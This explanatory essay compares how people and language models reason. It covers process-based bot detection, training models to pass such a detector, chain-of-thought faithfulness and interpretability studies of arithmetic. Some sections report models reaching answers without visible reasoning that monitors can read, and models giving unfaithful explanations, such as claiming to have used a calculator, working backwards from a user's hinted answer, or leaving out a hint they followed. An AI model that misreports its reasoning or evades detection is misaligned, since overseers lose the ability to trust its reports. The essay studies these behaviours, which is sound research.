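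In *Are they human?*, Schug and Lake (2026) used a similar task to detect language models taking part in online studies. They fitted a cognitive model to how participants recalled lists in order, which let them distinguish people from language models even when they had told the language models to imitate human memory limits.

### Thinking time

Reasoning models write out intermediate text before they answer, so researchers can compare the number of tokens a model writes with the time people take. In a study described by MIT News, de Varda and colleagues found that the problems that needed the most processing from these models also took people the longest.

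Later results vary with the task. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found the same relationship for problems that involve inferring an explanation, after accounting for the extra time it takes to read longer questions. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) found no general relationship for tasks with invented words, although one model, o4-mini, wrote more about the items that took people longer.

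Such a correlation is fairly weak evidence of a shared process, because almost any method takes longer on harder problems. Han-yu Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, looked for a more specific difference by comparing successful and failed attempts. The comparison uses Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the spread of the data, like the effect sizes in the post-training study.

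For example, if people repeat a winning choice 60% of the time, a model repeats it 80% of the time, and the spread within each group is 20 percentage points, then d is 1. A d of 0 means the averages are equal.

On a set of visual puzzles, models wrote much more when they failed than when they succeeded. The effect size (d) for the logarithm of length was between 1.47 and 3.13 for the four models with the most data, compared with −0.10 for people's solving times. Hard puzzles take longer and cause more failures, which explains some of this difference, so Wang also compared attempts at the same puzzle. In that comparison, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, while the models' failed attempts were still longer.

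This is probably because some people give up early. Among failed human attempts, the quickest quarter had a median of 16 edits to the puzzle grid, and the slowest quarter had a median of 79. The difference may therefore reflect patience more than the steps people take when they keep going. The contrast was less clear on another reasoning task, partly because each model made only five to eight errors.

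### Thirty tasks for people and agents

In May 2026, Rmus, Hardy and colleagues reported a much broader comparison, which they call a Process Turing Test. They gave 30 tasks to 97 people and collected 150 runs from agents built on three leading models of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Twenty-nine of the tasks came from psychology, and the other was a CAPTCHA, the kind of website check that asks visitors to select every square showing, for example, a traffic light.

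The researchers recorded overall performance and process features for each task. In the CAPTCHA, they measured whether solvers clicked the squares in order, how often the clicks changed direction and whether they selected too many squares. In the digit-recall task, the features included how fast accuracy fell as the lists grew and how often solvers swapped two digits.

People and agents had statistically matched performance on 13 of the tasks. Rmus and colleagues trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into groups, to tell the people's runs on these tasks from the agents'. They measured its success by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen human run a higher "human" score than a randomly chosen agent run.

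Suppose two people score 0.9 and 0.4 and two agents score 0.6 and 0.2. The person scores higher in three of the four possible person-agent pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The classifier averaged an AUC of 0.55 when it used performance alone and 0.88 when it used process features.

Mayank Agrawal, one of the study's authors, adds in the post *CAPTCHAs can still detect AI agents* that similarity in performance and similarity in process features were uncorrelated across the 30 tasks. An agent that scored about as well as people on a task was therefore no more likely to behave like them while doing it.

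The result is strong evidence that these agents behaved differently from people, but weaker evidence about their reasoning, because many of the process features are just more detailed outputs. For digit recall, they include separate accuracy scores for the first, middle and last digits of a list. Researchers also disagree about which measurements count as process data. *A framework for building cognitive process models* notes that researchers who study decisions treat eye movements as evidence about process, while those who study reading may treat them as the output to explain. It proposes that a measurement counts as process data when a model of the task includes an intermediate stage that predicts it.

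The agents also worked through a different interface, receiving screenshots and replying in text, while people watched the screen and clicked. In one memory task, people saw coloured squares disappear and then had to click where one of them had been. The agents' prompt refers to both the picture with the squares and the later blank one, so they could apparently look back at the squares. It would not be surprising if their errors on this task differed from people's, whatever process the agents used.

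The instructions for people and agents sometimes differed in ways that directly affect process features. In the Information Sampling Task, solvers turn over numbered tiles before judging which of two rows has the higher average. The researchers told people they would lose points for each tile they turned over, but the agents' prompt did not mention this. An agent that turned over more tiles than people did may just have had no reason to stop. In a task offering a smaller sum now or a larger one later, the researchers told agents to reason about the trade-off, but told people to choose whichever they preferred.

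Evaluators could test how much this matters by giving people the same screenshots and instructions as the agents. They could also train a classifier to separate two groups of people, such as beginners and experienced card players. If that classifier reached an AUC of 0.8, the AUC of 0.88 between people and agents would be weaker evidence of a different kind of reasoning. Richardson and colleagues point out that the study aimed to tell people from machines, not to measure how much of a process they share.

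### Training a model to pass

Rmus and colleagues then tried to close the gap by training. To compare the results with Centaur's, they used three tasks that they could present as text: the Information Sampling Task, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test and an Iowa Gambling Task shortened to ten draws. They fine-tuned five open models, with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion weights, in two ways.

One way was ordinary imitation training on people's actions. The other added a penalty when the model's process features differed from the human averages:

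loss = −log p(the person's action) + λ × (mismatch in process features)

The first term is averaged over the actions in the data. The number λ sets how much the mismatch matters, and at λ = 1 the two terms contribute equally.

Training the model to reduce the mismatch requires calculating how a small change in the weights would change each feature. Counting the model's choices doesn't work well for this, because a small change usually leaves the choice the same. Rmus and colleagues therefore calculated the features from the model's probabilities. For example, after drawing from deck C, the model might give deck A a probability of 0.15 for the next draw, B 0.10, C 0.30 and D 0.45.

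| Feature | Value for this draw | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stickiness | 0.30 | The probability of drawing from C again |
| Good-deck rate | 0.75 | C and D are the good decks, and 0.30 + 0.45 = 0.75 |
| Win-stay, if the last card won | 0.30 | The probability of staying with C |
| Lose-shift, if the last card lost | 0.70 | The probability of leaving C |

The program then picks a deck at random using these probabilities, adds the card's result to the transcript and moves on to the next draw. At the end, it averages each feature over the relevant draws and compares the averages with people's. If people's stickiness averaged 0.55 and the model's averaged 0.35, training would raise the model's probability of repeating a deck. This would happen whether people repeat decks from habit or because they expect them to pay best, so the model could match people's stickiness without learning the reason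 for it.

The table compares the results on the three tasks. Distance is the average absolute value of Cohen's d across the process features. The last column gives the share of runs that a classifier identified as human. The last two rows are averages over the five models.

| System | Distance from people | Runs classified as human |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.65 | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 1.36 | 8% |
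| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.07 | 0% |
| Centaur | 0.44 | 44% |
| Models trained on actions | 0.40 | 42% |
| Models trained on process features | 0.22 | 66% |

Training on process features clearly worked, but its advantage over training on actions was less consistent than it looks from the averages. More than half of the difference in distance comes from the smallest model, where training on process features cut the distance from 0.62 to 0.06. For the model with 32 billion weights, the two kinds of training gave almost the same distance (0.23 and 0.25).

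The two measures can also disagree. Among the models trained on process features, the largest was the furthest from people, with a distance of 0.40, yet the classifier labelled 90.5% of its runs as human. The classifier may have learned to separate people from ordinary, untuned agents, in which case it could label a run as human even if the run resembled neither.

### Withheld features and tasks

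The researchers also tested the trained models on features they had left out of training and on tasks other than the training task.

| Training | Features used in training | Withheld features, same task | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| On process features | 66% | 39% | 20% |
| On actions | 42% | 34% | 17% |

Some of the human likeness extended to features the models had not trained on (middle column). On those features, however, models trained on process features did slightly worse than Centaur, which reached 43% without such training. On other tasks, they largely lost their advantage over models trained on actions, and their average distance from people was slightly greater (0.66 against 0.62). They still did a little better than the same five models before fine-tuning, which the classifier identified as human in about 11% of runs.

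A model trained on stickiness and win-stay rates will match people on those features, but there is no particular reason to expect it to turn over as many tiles as people do in another task. Similarly, the forger Van Meegeren baked his paint so that it passed the alcohol test, but it failed the tests he had not prepared for.

Wang and colleagues found the same limit without any fine-tuning. When they showed GPT-5.4 five people's results on a memory task, its scores on that task became more human-like. Showing it people's results on a different memory task made little difference, even though both tasks depend on working memory.

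Withheld features from the same task are a weaker test than they appear if evaluators can calculate them from the trained ones. Suppose a run of the card game has nine draws after the first, six following a win and three following a loss. If the model stays after 80% of wins and shifts after 60% of losses, its stickiness must be (6 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.4) / 9, or about 0.67. Training on win-stay and lose-shift rates would therefore also determine stickiness, except for differences in how often the model wins. Evaluators should withhold features that the trained ones do not determine, such as the order in which someone opens boxes when the model has trained only on how many to open.

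Agrawal and Matt Hardy, who co-wrote the study, have a commercial interest in its results. Y Combinator's *Proof of Human* page lists them as founders of a company that sells software for detecting bots and verifying that users are human, which gives them a reason to emphasise differences between people and agents. To their credit, they also showed how to train a model to defeat their test. But the finding that the test still works when the model's trainers don't know which features it uses suits a company that can keep those features secret, so an independent team should repeat it with more than three tasks and a larger sample of people.

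Agrawal accepts in *Proof of Human as a research agenda, not a product feature* that some models will eventually imitate human patterns, and argues that a detector only has to make imitation cost more than it is worth. That is a sensible aim for a website trying to keep out bots, but it is not enough for an evaluator studying how a model reasons. A developer might pay for the imitation anyway, and spending that money would not make the model's process human.

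Before testing a model, an evaluator should withhold some process features and some whole tasks from the developer, and give most weight to the results on the withheld tasks. If the model matches people on those tasks, it is less likely to have been trained to pass, though it could still be using a non-human process that behaves similarly on them. The evaluator also has to replace withheld tasks after publishing them. Rmus and colleagues suggest generating new tasks automatically, which would take less work, but each new task would also need new data from people.

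## What a model's own explanations show

The text that reasoning models write before they answer gives evaluators another record of the steps, and it often looks human. Given 47 × 86, a model may write that 47 × 80 is 3,760 and 47 × 6 is 282, then add the two to get 4,042, much as a person would on paper. But text like this can have three different functions:

- Working memory: the model needs the results it has written down to reach the answer.
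- Justification: the model has already settled on an answer and writes steps that lead to it.
- Later report: someone asks how the model got its answer, and it writes an explanation.

A model's written reasoning is faithful to the degree that it reflects the computation that produced the answer. When the model uses that reasoning as working memory, it is at least partly faithful, because the answer depends on it. A justification or a later report may be accurate or invented, and an invented one can read just as well as an accurate one.

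### When the answer depends on the text

A transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token. By writing 282, it stores a result that it can read back later. To test whether the model uses that result, an evaluator can stop it after that line, change 282 to 292 and let it continue. A model that relies on the written number should now answer 4,052. If it still answers 4,042, it either didn't need the number or corrected it.

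If the model's answer follows the edit, that is good evidence that its process matches a person's at the level of the written steps. The model really does split 86 into 80 and 6 and add the partial products. How it multiplied 47 by 6 is still unknown, and it may have used a method no person would.

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, made a cruder edit on a much larger scale. They gave three open models 50 requests, such as listing the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. One item per request, in this case Einstein, appeared in over 99% of the lists. The researchers then added a sentence to the model's reasoning with a reason to leave that item out. When the reason was a hatred of humans, the item appeared in only 26% of DeepSeek-R1's lists and about 8% of the two Qwen models' lists.

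So the text can change the answer. But the inserted sentence contained a decision about the list, and a model might follow such a decision even if it doesn't normally need its own written steps. In *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) penalised unfaithful text to try to make models rely on their written reasoning, but the answers were often still causally independent of it.

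The difficulty of the task may explain much of this disagreement. Richardson and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that written reasoning contributes to the answer when a model can't solve the problem without it, and often doesn't otherwise. An evaluator can therefore give the model the same problems with and without room to reason. If it solves 90 out of 100 with written reasoning and 30 without, the writing helped on at least 60. The evaluator still needs to edit the steps and see whether the answer changes, because the extra tokens may have helped only by giving the network more computation.

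The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that recent models solve more hard problems without visible reasoning. According to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems this way that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models managed problems that would take about 6. An evaluator who has shown that one model needs its written steps therefore can't assume that its successor does. OpenAI researchers report in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that models get better at reasoning without writing as they get better at predicting text in pretraining. So as models get better at imitating human text, evaluators may have less written reasoning that the answers depend on.

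### Reasoning towards an answer already chosen

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, found that models trained to follow instructions often settle on an answer before writing any reasoning. The researchers could already read the answer from the model's internal activity at that point. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) used similar early activity to predict whether a model would argue for a suggested answer. Neither result proves that the written reasoning has no effect on the final answer. A person may also start with a hunch, then confirm or reject it while working through the problem.

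Imitation training makes a model's explanation weak evidence of how it reached its answer. A network that has learned to predict worked solutions can write the steps that usually accompany an answer, whatever method it used. A model that multiplies as people do and one that uses another method may therefore be almost equally likely to write out the schoolbook steps, so the likelihood ratio would be close to 1. Tidy explanations should be especially easy to imitate because, as Richardson and colleagues point out, people rarely record the failed attempts behind their finished work.

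Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes three cases in which researchers compared the written steps of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small and now old model, with the computation inside it. In one, the model had to find the square root of 0.64 as part of a longer calculation. The step it wrote, 0.8, matched its internal computation, in which the researchers could see it working out the square root of 64.

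In another case, the model had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it can't easily calculate. It wrote that it had used a calculator, but it didn't have one, and the researchers found no sign of any calculation. They concluded that it was probably guessing, though their tools capture only part of what the network does and could have missed a calculation. The guess might also have drawn on general knowledge, such as the fact that the cosines of arbitrary numbers are most often near 1 or −1.

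The remaining case used the same cosine, but the user claimed to have worked out the problem by hand and got 4. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5. Internally, the model divided 4 by 5 and then wrote that the cosine was 0.8. (In radians it is about 0.755, which gives 3.78.) The written explanation presented 0.8 as a step towards the answer, although the model had derived it from the user's answer. When the researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of the 4 and the 5, it became less likely to write 0.8.

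An evaluator without access to the internals can tell whether a model is working backwards by varying the hint. If the user claims to have got 3, a model that works backwards should write that the cosine is 0.6, and if the user claims 2, it should write 0.4. A model that calculates the cosine should write the same value every time. Anthropic's researchers also ran this test, and in the cosine problem Claude's steps led to whatever answer the user had suggested. In the square-root problem, it kept finding that the square root of 64 is 8, despite some second-guessing.

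These examples show that one model can write both faithful and unfaithful reasoning, and that it wrote the unfaithful kind on the harder problem. They don't show how common either kind is, because the researchers chose a few short problems and already had a good idea of what they would find.

### How often models acknowledge a hint

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, measured this on a larger scale with 12 open reasoning models and 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered each question first without a hint, then with various hints that all pointed to the same randomly chosen wrong option. If the model switched to that option, Young counted the hint as an influence and checked whether the reasoning acknowledged it.

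Over 41,832 runs, the models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases that could be checked this way, and they acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had little relation to model size.

The table gives the rates for five kinds of hint. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The alternative method counted any text containing certain keywords as an acknowledgment and sent the rest to a panel of three other models.

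| What the hint claimed | Cases | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model had given this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's data lists this answer as correct | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
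| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods differ most on the hint that cites a professor. A model might write that the professor favours B and that it will check for itself, then argue for B on other grounds. A keyword search counts this as an acknowledgment, but a judge looking for dependence on the hint may not. Both readings are defensible, so a percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers defined acknowledgment. The wording of the hints probably matters as well. Young used more explicit hints than an earlier study by Chen and colleagues, and found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 39% in the earlier study.

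The hints may not have caused all 10,276 switches. Adding any sentence to a question can change a model's answer, and with three options to switch to, about a third of random switches would land on the hinted one. Young's runs did not include a condition with an irrelevant sentence. A model that switched for some other reason had no influence from the hint to acknowledge, so the true rate of acknowledgment may be higher.

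How often models appear to disclose a hint also depends on whether an evaluator reads their reasoning or their final answers. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young describes this as suppression, but a final answer is usually a short solution written for a reader, and it also leaves out false starts. Young's follow-up, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), found that neither text mentioned the hint in 11.8% of the cases where models followed it.

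Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Suppose a hint leads a model to consider option B first, and the model then finds a decisive argument for B. Its written reasoning describes the argument that produced the answer and omits only what drew attention to B. *Thought Branches* (2025) raises another possibility, that a hint might act as a slight bias that builds up over many sentences. Researchers can investigate this by restarting the reasoning from different points, generating many continuations from each and seeing where the hinted answer becomes more common. A sudden rise after one sentence would suggest that the sentence did much to move the model toward that answer.

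I think this objection is right but limited. When a model omits a hint that changed its answer, its explanation is incomplete, but the steps it did write may still have contributed to the answer. Claude's explanation of its cosine calculation is a clearer failure because it lists the steps in a different order from the one in which the model computed them.

### Asking the model afterwards

A report written after the answer is usually even weaker evidence, because the answer can't depend on it. Hao and colleagues asked their models why they had left the expected item off the list. When the inserted reason was a hatred of humans, DeepSeek-R1 gave that reason 5% of the time, the larger Qwen model 18% and the smaller one 1%. The models often gave respectable reasons instead, such as wanting to cover a range of fields.

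The models did better when the inserted reason was milder, for example that pseudo-scientific groups had misused Einstein's name. The rates were then 35%, 71% and 14%. Training to avoid hateful statements may explain part of the difference.

The figures for DeepSeek-R1 may be too low. Hao and colleagues describe asking the follow-up question for all 30,000 samples with an inserted reason, but when the reason was mild, DeepSeek-R1 had kept the expected item in 44% of its lists, and those lists had no omission to explain. This can't account for the Qwen models' results with the hateful reason, since those models nearly always left the item out. They also can't always have lost access to the earlier text, because one of the answers that disclosed the reason refers to the model's private reasoning.

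Such reports may simply imitate the explanations people give. People who leave Einstein off a list often say they wanted variety, so a network trained on their writing can give the same explanation whatever caused its own omission. Similarly, Claude described carrying the 1 after adding by a different method. Anthropic suggests that it learned to explain addition from human writing but had to learn to do the addition without such help.

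To test whether a model's explanation contains anything specific to the run, an evaluator could show a fresh copy of the model the question and the finished list, without the reasoning, and ask why somebody might have left Einstein out. If the copy's explanations resemble the original's, the original probably drew on general knowledge about lists rather than a record of what it had done.

### How well people explain themselves

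Psychologists have used a similar comparison on people. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people asked why they did something often give whatever cause seems plausible, and that outside observers tend to guess the same causes. In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. About 40% picked the far-right pair and 12% the far-left pair. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had affected their choice when the researchers suggested it.

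Nisbett and Wilson also discuss an older experiment by Norman Maier that resembles a hint test. Participants had to tie together two cords that hung from the ceiling too far apart to reach at once. When they got stuck, Maier walked past and set one of the cords swinging, as if by accident. Many then quickly tied a weight to a cord and swung it within reach. Even after Maier questioned them further, just under a third said that the swinging cord had helped.

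We can't compare this directly with the 69.7% in Young's study, because some of Maier's participants may not have noticed the cord, whereas each model had to process the hint as part of its text. But the experiment shows that people also follow hints without reporting them. An unfaithful explanation therefore doesn't by itself show that a model's process is unlike ours. It isn't evidence of similarity either, because a model could have learned from people how to give plausible reasons.

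People report their thinking more reliably while they are doing a task. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people can then accurately report what they are attending to. Someone multiplying 47 by 86 in their head can say "282" aloud as they reach it, without much effect on how they do the calculation. Asking them to explain or justify each step affects it more, because it makes them think about things they would otherwise have ignored. There are also steps people can't report. For example, an adult who knows that 7 × 6 is 42 usually can't say how the number came to mind.

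Ericsson and Simon's account is compatible with most of the failures that Nisbett and Wilson collected. The researchers asked shoppers about the causes of their choices after they had chosen, and no shopper could see the effect of an item's position, which appeared only when the researchers compared many choices. A model given a hint has a similar limitation, because it has no access to the answer it would have given without the hint.

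Richardson and colleagues propose scoring people's think-aloud transcripts and models' records of their steps with the same rubric. The human transcripts should come from people who spoke their thoughts as they worked, without having to justify them, and the model's answer should depend on the text being scored. If researchers compare a person's running thoughts with a model's polished justification, they may find differences that come only from the kind of text they collected.

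Evaluators can also apply the editing test to people. While someone is multiplying on paper, an experimenter could replace the page with a copy on which 282 has become 292. If the person and the model both then answer 4,052, both relied on the written partial product. The evaluator can conclude this without trusting the person's or the model's explanation of the method.

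## Examining the computation inside the model

An evaluator can change a number in a model's written reasoning, such as 282 to 292, and see whether the answer changes too. Interpretability researchers try to do the same with steps the model never writes down. They look for those steps in the network's internal activity, trace how one leads to another, and alter one to see what happens to the answer.

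### Features, traces and interventions

When a model processes a prompt, each of its artificial neurons takes a value called its activation. Researchers can record every activation, but single neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a second network to reproduce the output of the model's neurons using different units called features. Training penalised the second network for having many features active at once. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the second network had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as Texas or a number ending in 6. The researchers named each feature by looking at the text passages that activated it most.

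The next step is to trace how features affect one another on a particular prompt. An earlier feature's contribution to a later one is

contribution = activation of the earlier feature × strength of the connection.

If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 2 and a connection of 0.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", it contributes 1 to that feature. A feature becomes active when the contributions it receives add up to more than a threshold, so researchers can work backwards from the answer to the prompt. The full diagram of these connections may contain millions of them even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues keep only the features with the most influence on the answer, about a tenth of the total, and lose about 20% of the behaviour that the diagram explains.

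The diagram describes the second network, which might produce the same activations as the original model in a different way. The researchers therefore finish by testing the diagram on the original model. They suppress or boost a group of features while the model processes the prompt, and check whether the other features and the answer change as the diagram predicts.

### From Dallas to Austin by way of Texas

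Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used these methods to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person working this out would think of Texas first and then of its capital. The model might do the same, or it might have learned from similar sentences that "Dallas" and "capital" go with "Austin".

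The diagram showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to promote "Austin". But Dallas and Texas often occur together in text, so "Texas" features might become active whenever the model reads about Dallas, even if it doesn't use them to produce the answer.

To find out, the researchers gave the model the same sentence with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas" and identified the features for California. They then reran the Dallas sentence with the "Texas" features suppressed and the "California" ones activated, and the model answered "Sacramento". If "Texas" had been only a by-product, the answer should have stayed the same, because the sentence still mentioned Dallas.

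Suppressing other groups of features also had the expected effects. Without the "Dallas" features, the model named other state capitals. Without the features for naming a capital, it gave words that were not capitals.

The diagram also contained direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step route. The swap shows that the route through Texas can determine the answer, but not that the model depends on it alone. People may well have both routes too, since someone who grew up in Texas hardly needs to work out which state Dallas is in. The model's two steps match those of a person who does work it out, but this comparison doesn't explain how either of them gets from "Texas" to "Austin".

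Interventions can mislead when they are too strong. Lindsey and colleagues also replaced Texas with places that were not US states, but they then had to activate the new features more strongly to change the answer. A strong enough intervention may put a network into an internal state that no ordinary prompt would produce, and its behaviour in that state is weaker evidence of how it normally works.

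### How Claude adds 36 and 59

A person adding 36 and 59 on paper adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes 5, carries 1, and adds 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 95 without writing any intermediate steps. Researchers traced two main kinds of path to the answer, which run in parallel inside the model.

| Path | What the features respond to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the sum | A number near 36 plus a number near 60 | The sum is near 92 |
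| Last digit | A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 | The sum ends in 5 |
| Both together | A sum near 92 that ends in 5 | 95 |

The features for "near 92" make all the numbers around 92 more likely, and the features for "ends in 5" do the same for 85, 95 and 105. Only 95 gets strong support from both. The estimate doesn't have to be very accurate, because any ten whole numbers in a row include exactly one that ends in 5. If the first path only narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, the second path leaves only 95.

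This method doesn't need a carry. Column addition has to carry the 1 because the tens column contains only 3 and 5. The estimate uses the approximate size of both full numbers, so it already includes the extra ten.

Ameisen and colleagues checked the paths by suppressing features in each. When they suppressed the features for a first number ending in 6, the last-digit path largely shut down, but the estimate of about 92 remained. When they suppressed the features for approximate size instead, the last-digit path worked as before. These results support the separation of the two paths. The evidence is weaker that the model replaces a missing digit by using the other one twice. It answered 98 with the features for 6 suppressed, which fits 9 + 9, but 91 with the features for 9 suppressed, when 6 + 6 would give 92. The researchers warn against reading much into the exact numbers.

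The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in references to journal articles, so the model had not just memorised "36 + 59 = 95". In one reference, the model had to predict the year in which volume 36 of a journal appeared. The journal's volume numbers count from 1959, so the answer was 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

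The researchers also asked the model how it had got 95. It wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. When they traced how the model produced 95 in this conversation, they found the same features as before, so it had not switched to the school method in response to a user. Its explanation therefore did not accurately describe how it had computed the answer.

### Narrow rules, circles and carries

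Accounts of how other models add look quite different at first. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied individual neurons in four models, including Llama 3 8B. They found that about 200 neurons, or 1.5%, in each of the middle and later layers were enough for the model to do most of its arithmetic. Each neuron applies a narrow rule. For 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and makes all the numbers in that range slightly more likely. Other neurons respond when the answer has a certain remainder or the first number is in a certain range. The model outputs the right answer, 158, because many of these neurons each make it slightly more likely.

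Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and contrast it with both memorised answers and a general algorithm such as column addition. They assigned 91% of the most important neurons to one of their types of rule. The fit is often rough, though, because they counted a neuron as following a rule if the prompts that activated it overlapped enough with the ones the rule predicts.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, began with how models represent numbers. In three models, they found that each number corresponds to a position along a line together with a position on each of four circles. The circles have 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps to a full turn, and a number a sits on the circle with T steps at an angle of

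360° × a / T.

To add two numbers, the model adds their angles, as if moving the hand of a clock. On the ten-step circle, 36 is at 216° (after three full turns) and 59 is at 324°. The angles add up to 540°, the same position as 180°, where numbers ending in 5 are. On the hundred-step circle, 36 is at 129.6° and 59 is at 212.4°. They add up to 342°, the position of 95. In principle the hundred-step circle could give the whole answer, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6° apart, compared with 36° on the ten-step circle, so a small error would change the result.

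Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this account by giving the older model GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number, then replacing the model's activity for that number with what their formula predicts for the right one. This raised the score of the correct answer by 7.2 on average, compared with 8.3 when they used the model's real activity for the right number. A formula with the same number of terms but no circles raised it by only 3.1. So the circles capture most of what the model uses to represent numbers when it adds. They worked less well for some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5.

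This is stronger evidence about how the model represents numbers than about how it adds them. Kantamneni and Tegmark note that earlier researchers found some small networks with circular representations that do not add angles in this way. Two networks can therefore place numbers on the same circles and still add them differently.

The three accounts are more compatible than they sound. The clock account describes how the model represents numbers, and the other two describe parts of the calculation. Ameisen and colleagues point out that their estimate features resemble a less precise version of the clock method, that their last-digit features resemble a more precise one, and that Nikankin and colleagues' rules also concern either size or remainders. But they add that some of their features, such as one for sums that begin with 9, do not fit the circles well.

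It would be too quick to conclude that language models never carry. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, had the model Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers. The model writes the leftmost digit first, so it has to anticipate any carry from columns it has not reached yet. Wen and colleagues found that its internal activity tracks a quantity they call the carry potential, which is the total of the columns to the right, each weighted by its place. For the hundreds digit of 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so the carry potential is

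1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51.

The true carry is the whole-number part, 1, so the hundreds digit is 1 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 6 and the sum is 651. According to Wen and colleagues, the model estimates the value before rounding with some error, then in effect rounds it down. If the true value is 0.98, a small error can push the estimate past 1, and the model writes a digit that is one too high. Most of its mistakes were digits one too high or one too low.

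*Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small model that learned to represent carries explicitly when researchers trained it on multiplication in a suitable format. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found that models trained only on addition may or may not represent numbers on circles, depending on how the software splits the numbers into tokens. Different models, or the same network with different training, may therefore add in different ways. A finding about Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024, may not hold for a current one.

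### The same sum in symbols, words and code

A person who can add 36 and 59 can normally also work out how many apples are in a box of 36 and a box of 59 combined. We would expect them to use the same addition for both. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (July 2026), Naganna, Sijan and Kalita tested whether this is also true of three Llama 3 models. They wrote the same calculations as bare sums, word problems and Python code, and looked for the neurons that mattered most in each format.

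A fairly small set of neurons was important in all three. When the researchers disabled the other neurons in the later layers, the models still added and subtracted nearly as well as before. Disabling only the shared set made performance collapse quickly, while disabling the same number of random neurons had little effect.

Naganna and colleagues then took calculations that a model got right in one format and wrong in another. They copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful attempt into the failed one. Copying the activity of about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80% to 85% in multiplication. They conclude that the model uses the same circuit when it fails, but with different activity.

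The repairs are weaker evidence for this than they seem from the percentages. The researchers took the neurons from the later layers, and in Llama 3 8B a simple classifier could already read the answer from the network's activity at layer 19 of 32. Copying activity from that layer onwards may just have put the right answer into the failed attempt. This would still show that both formats use the same neurons to deliver the answer, but not that the model calculates it in the same way in both.

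The neurons' roles also varied somewhat across formats. Only 54% of the shared neurons for addition followed exactly the same types of rule in all three formats, and the average for the four operations was 31%. Agreement was often partial, since a neuron can follow several types of rule and keep only some of them when the format changes. The study also looked only at elementary arithmetic and did not examine how the models move numbers from the prompt to the place where they calculate, which is the earlier stage where a word problem and a bare sum differ most.

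### How people add in their heads

The school method is only one way people add. Psychologists study the others by timing people, counting their errors and asking them what they did.

People add more slowly and less accurately when a sum requires a carry. In *Non-adaptive strategy selection in adults with high mathematical anxiety*, adults with little anxiety about mathematics took 5.1 seconds on average for sums without a carry and 6.9 seconds for sums with one, and their accuracy fell from 84% to 78%. For anxious adults, the average time rose from 7.0 to 10.9 seconds and accuracy fell from 81% to 73%. *Looking into the Calculating Mind*, a review of eye-tracking research, also reports that carrying slows people down.

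These results fit the idea that many people add column by column and need extra time to carry. But according to *Categorical and continuous*, time and errors also increase with the sum of the units digits. People find 24 + 37, where the units add up to 11, easier than 17 + 39, where they add up to 16, although both need a carry and the totals are similar.

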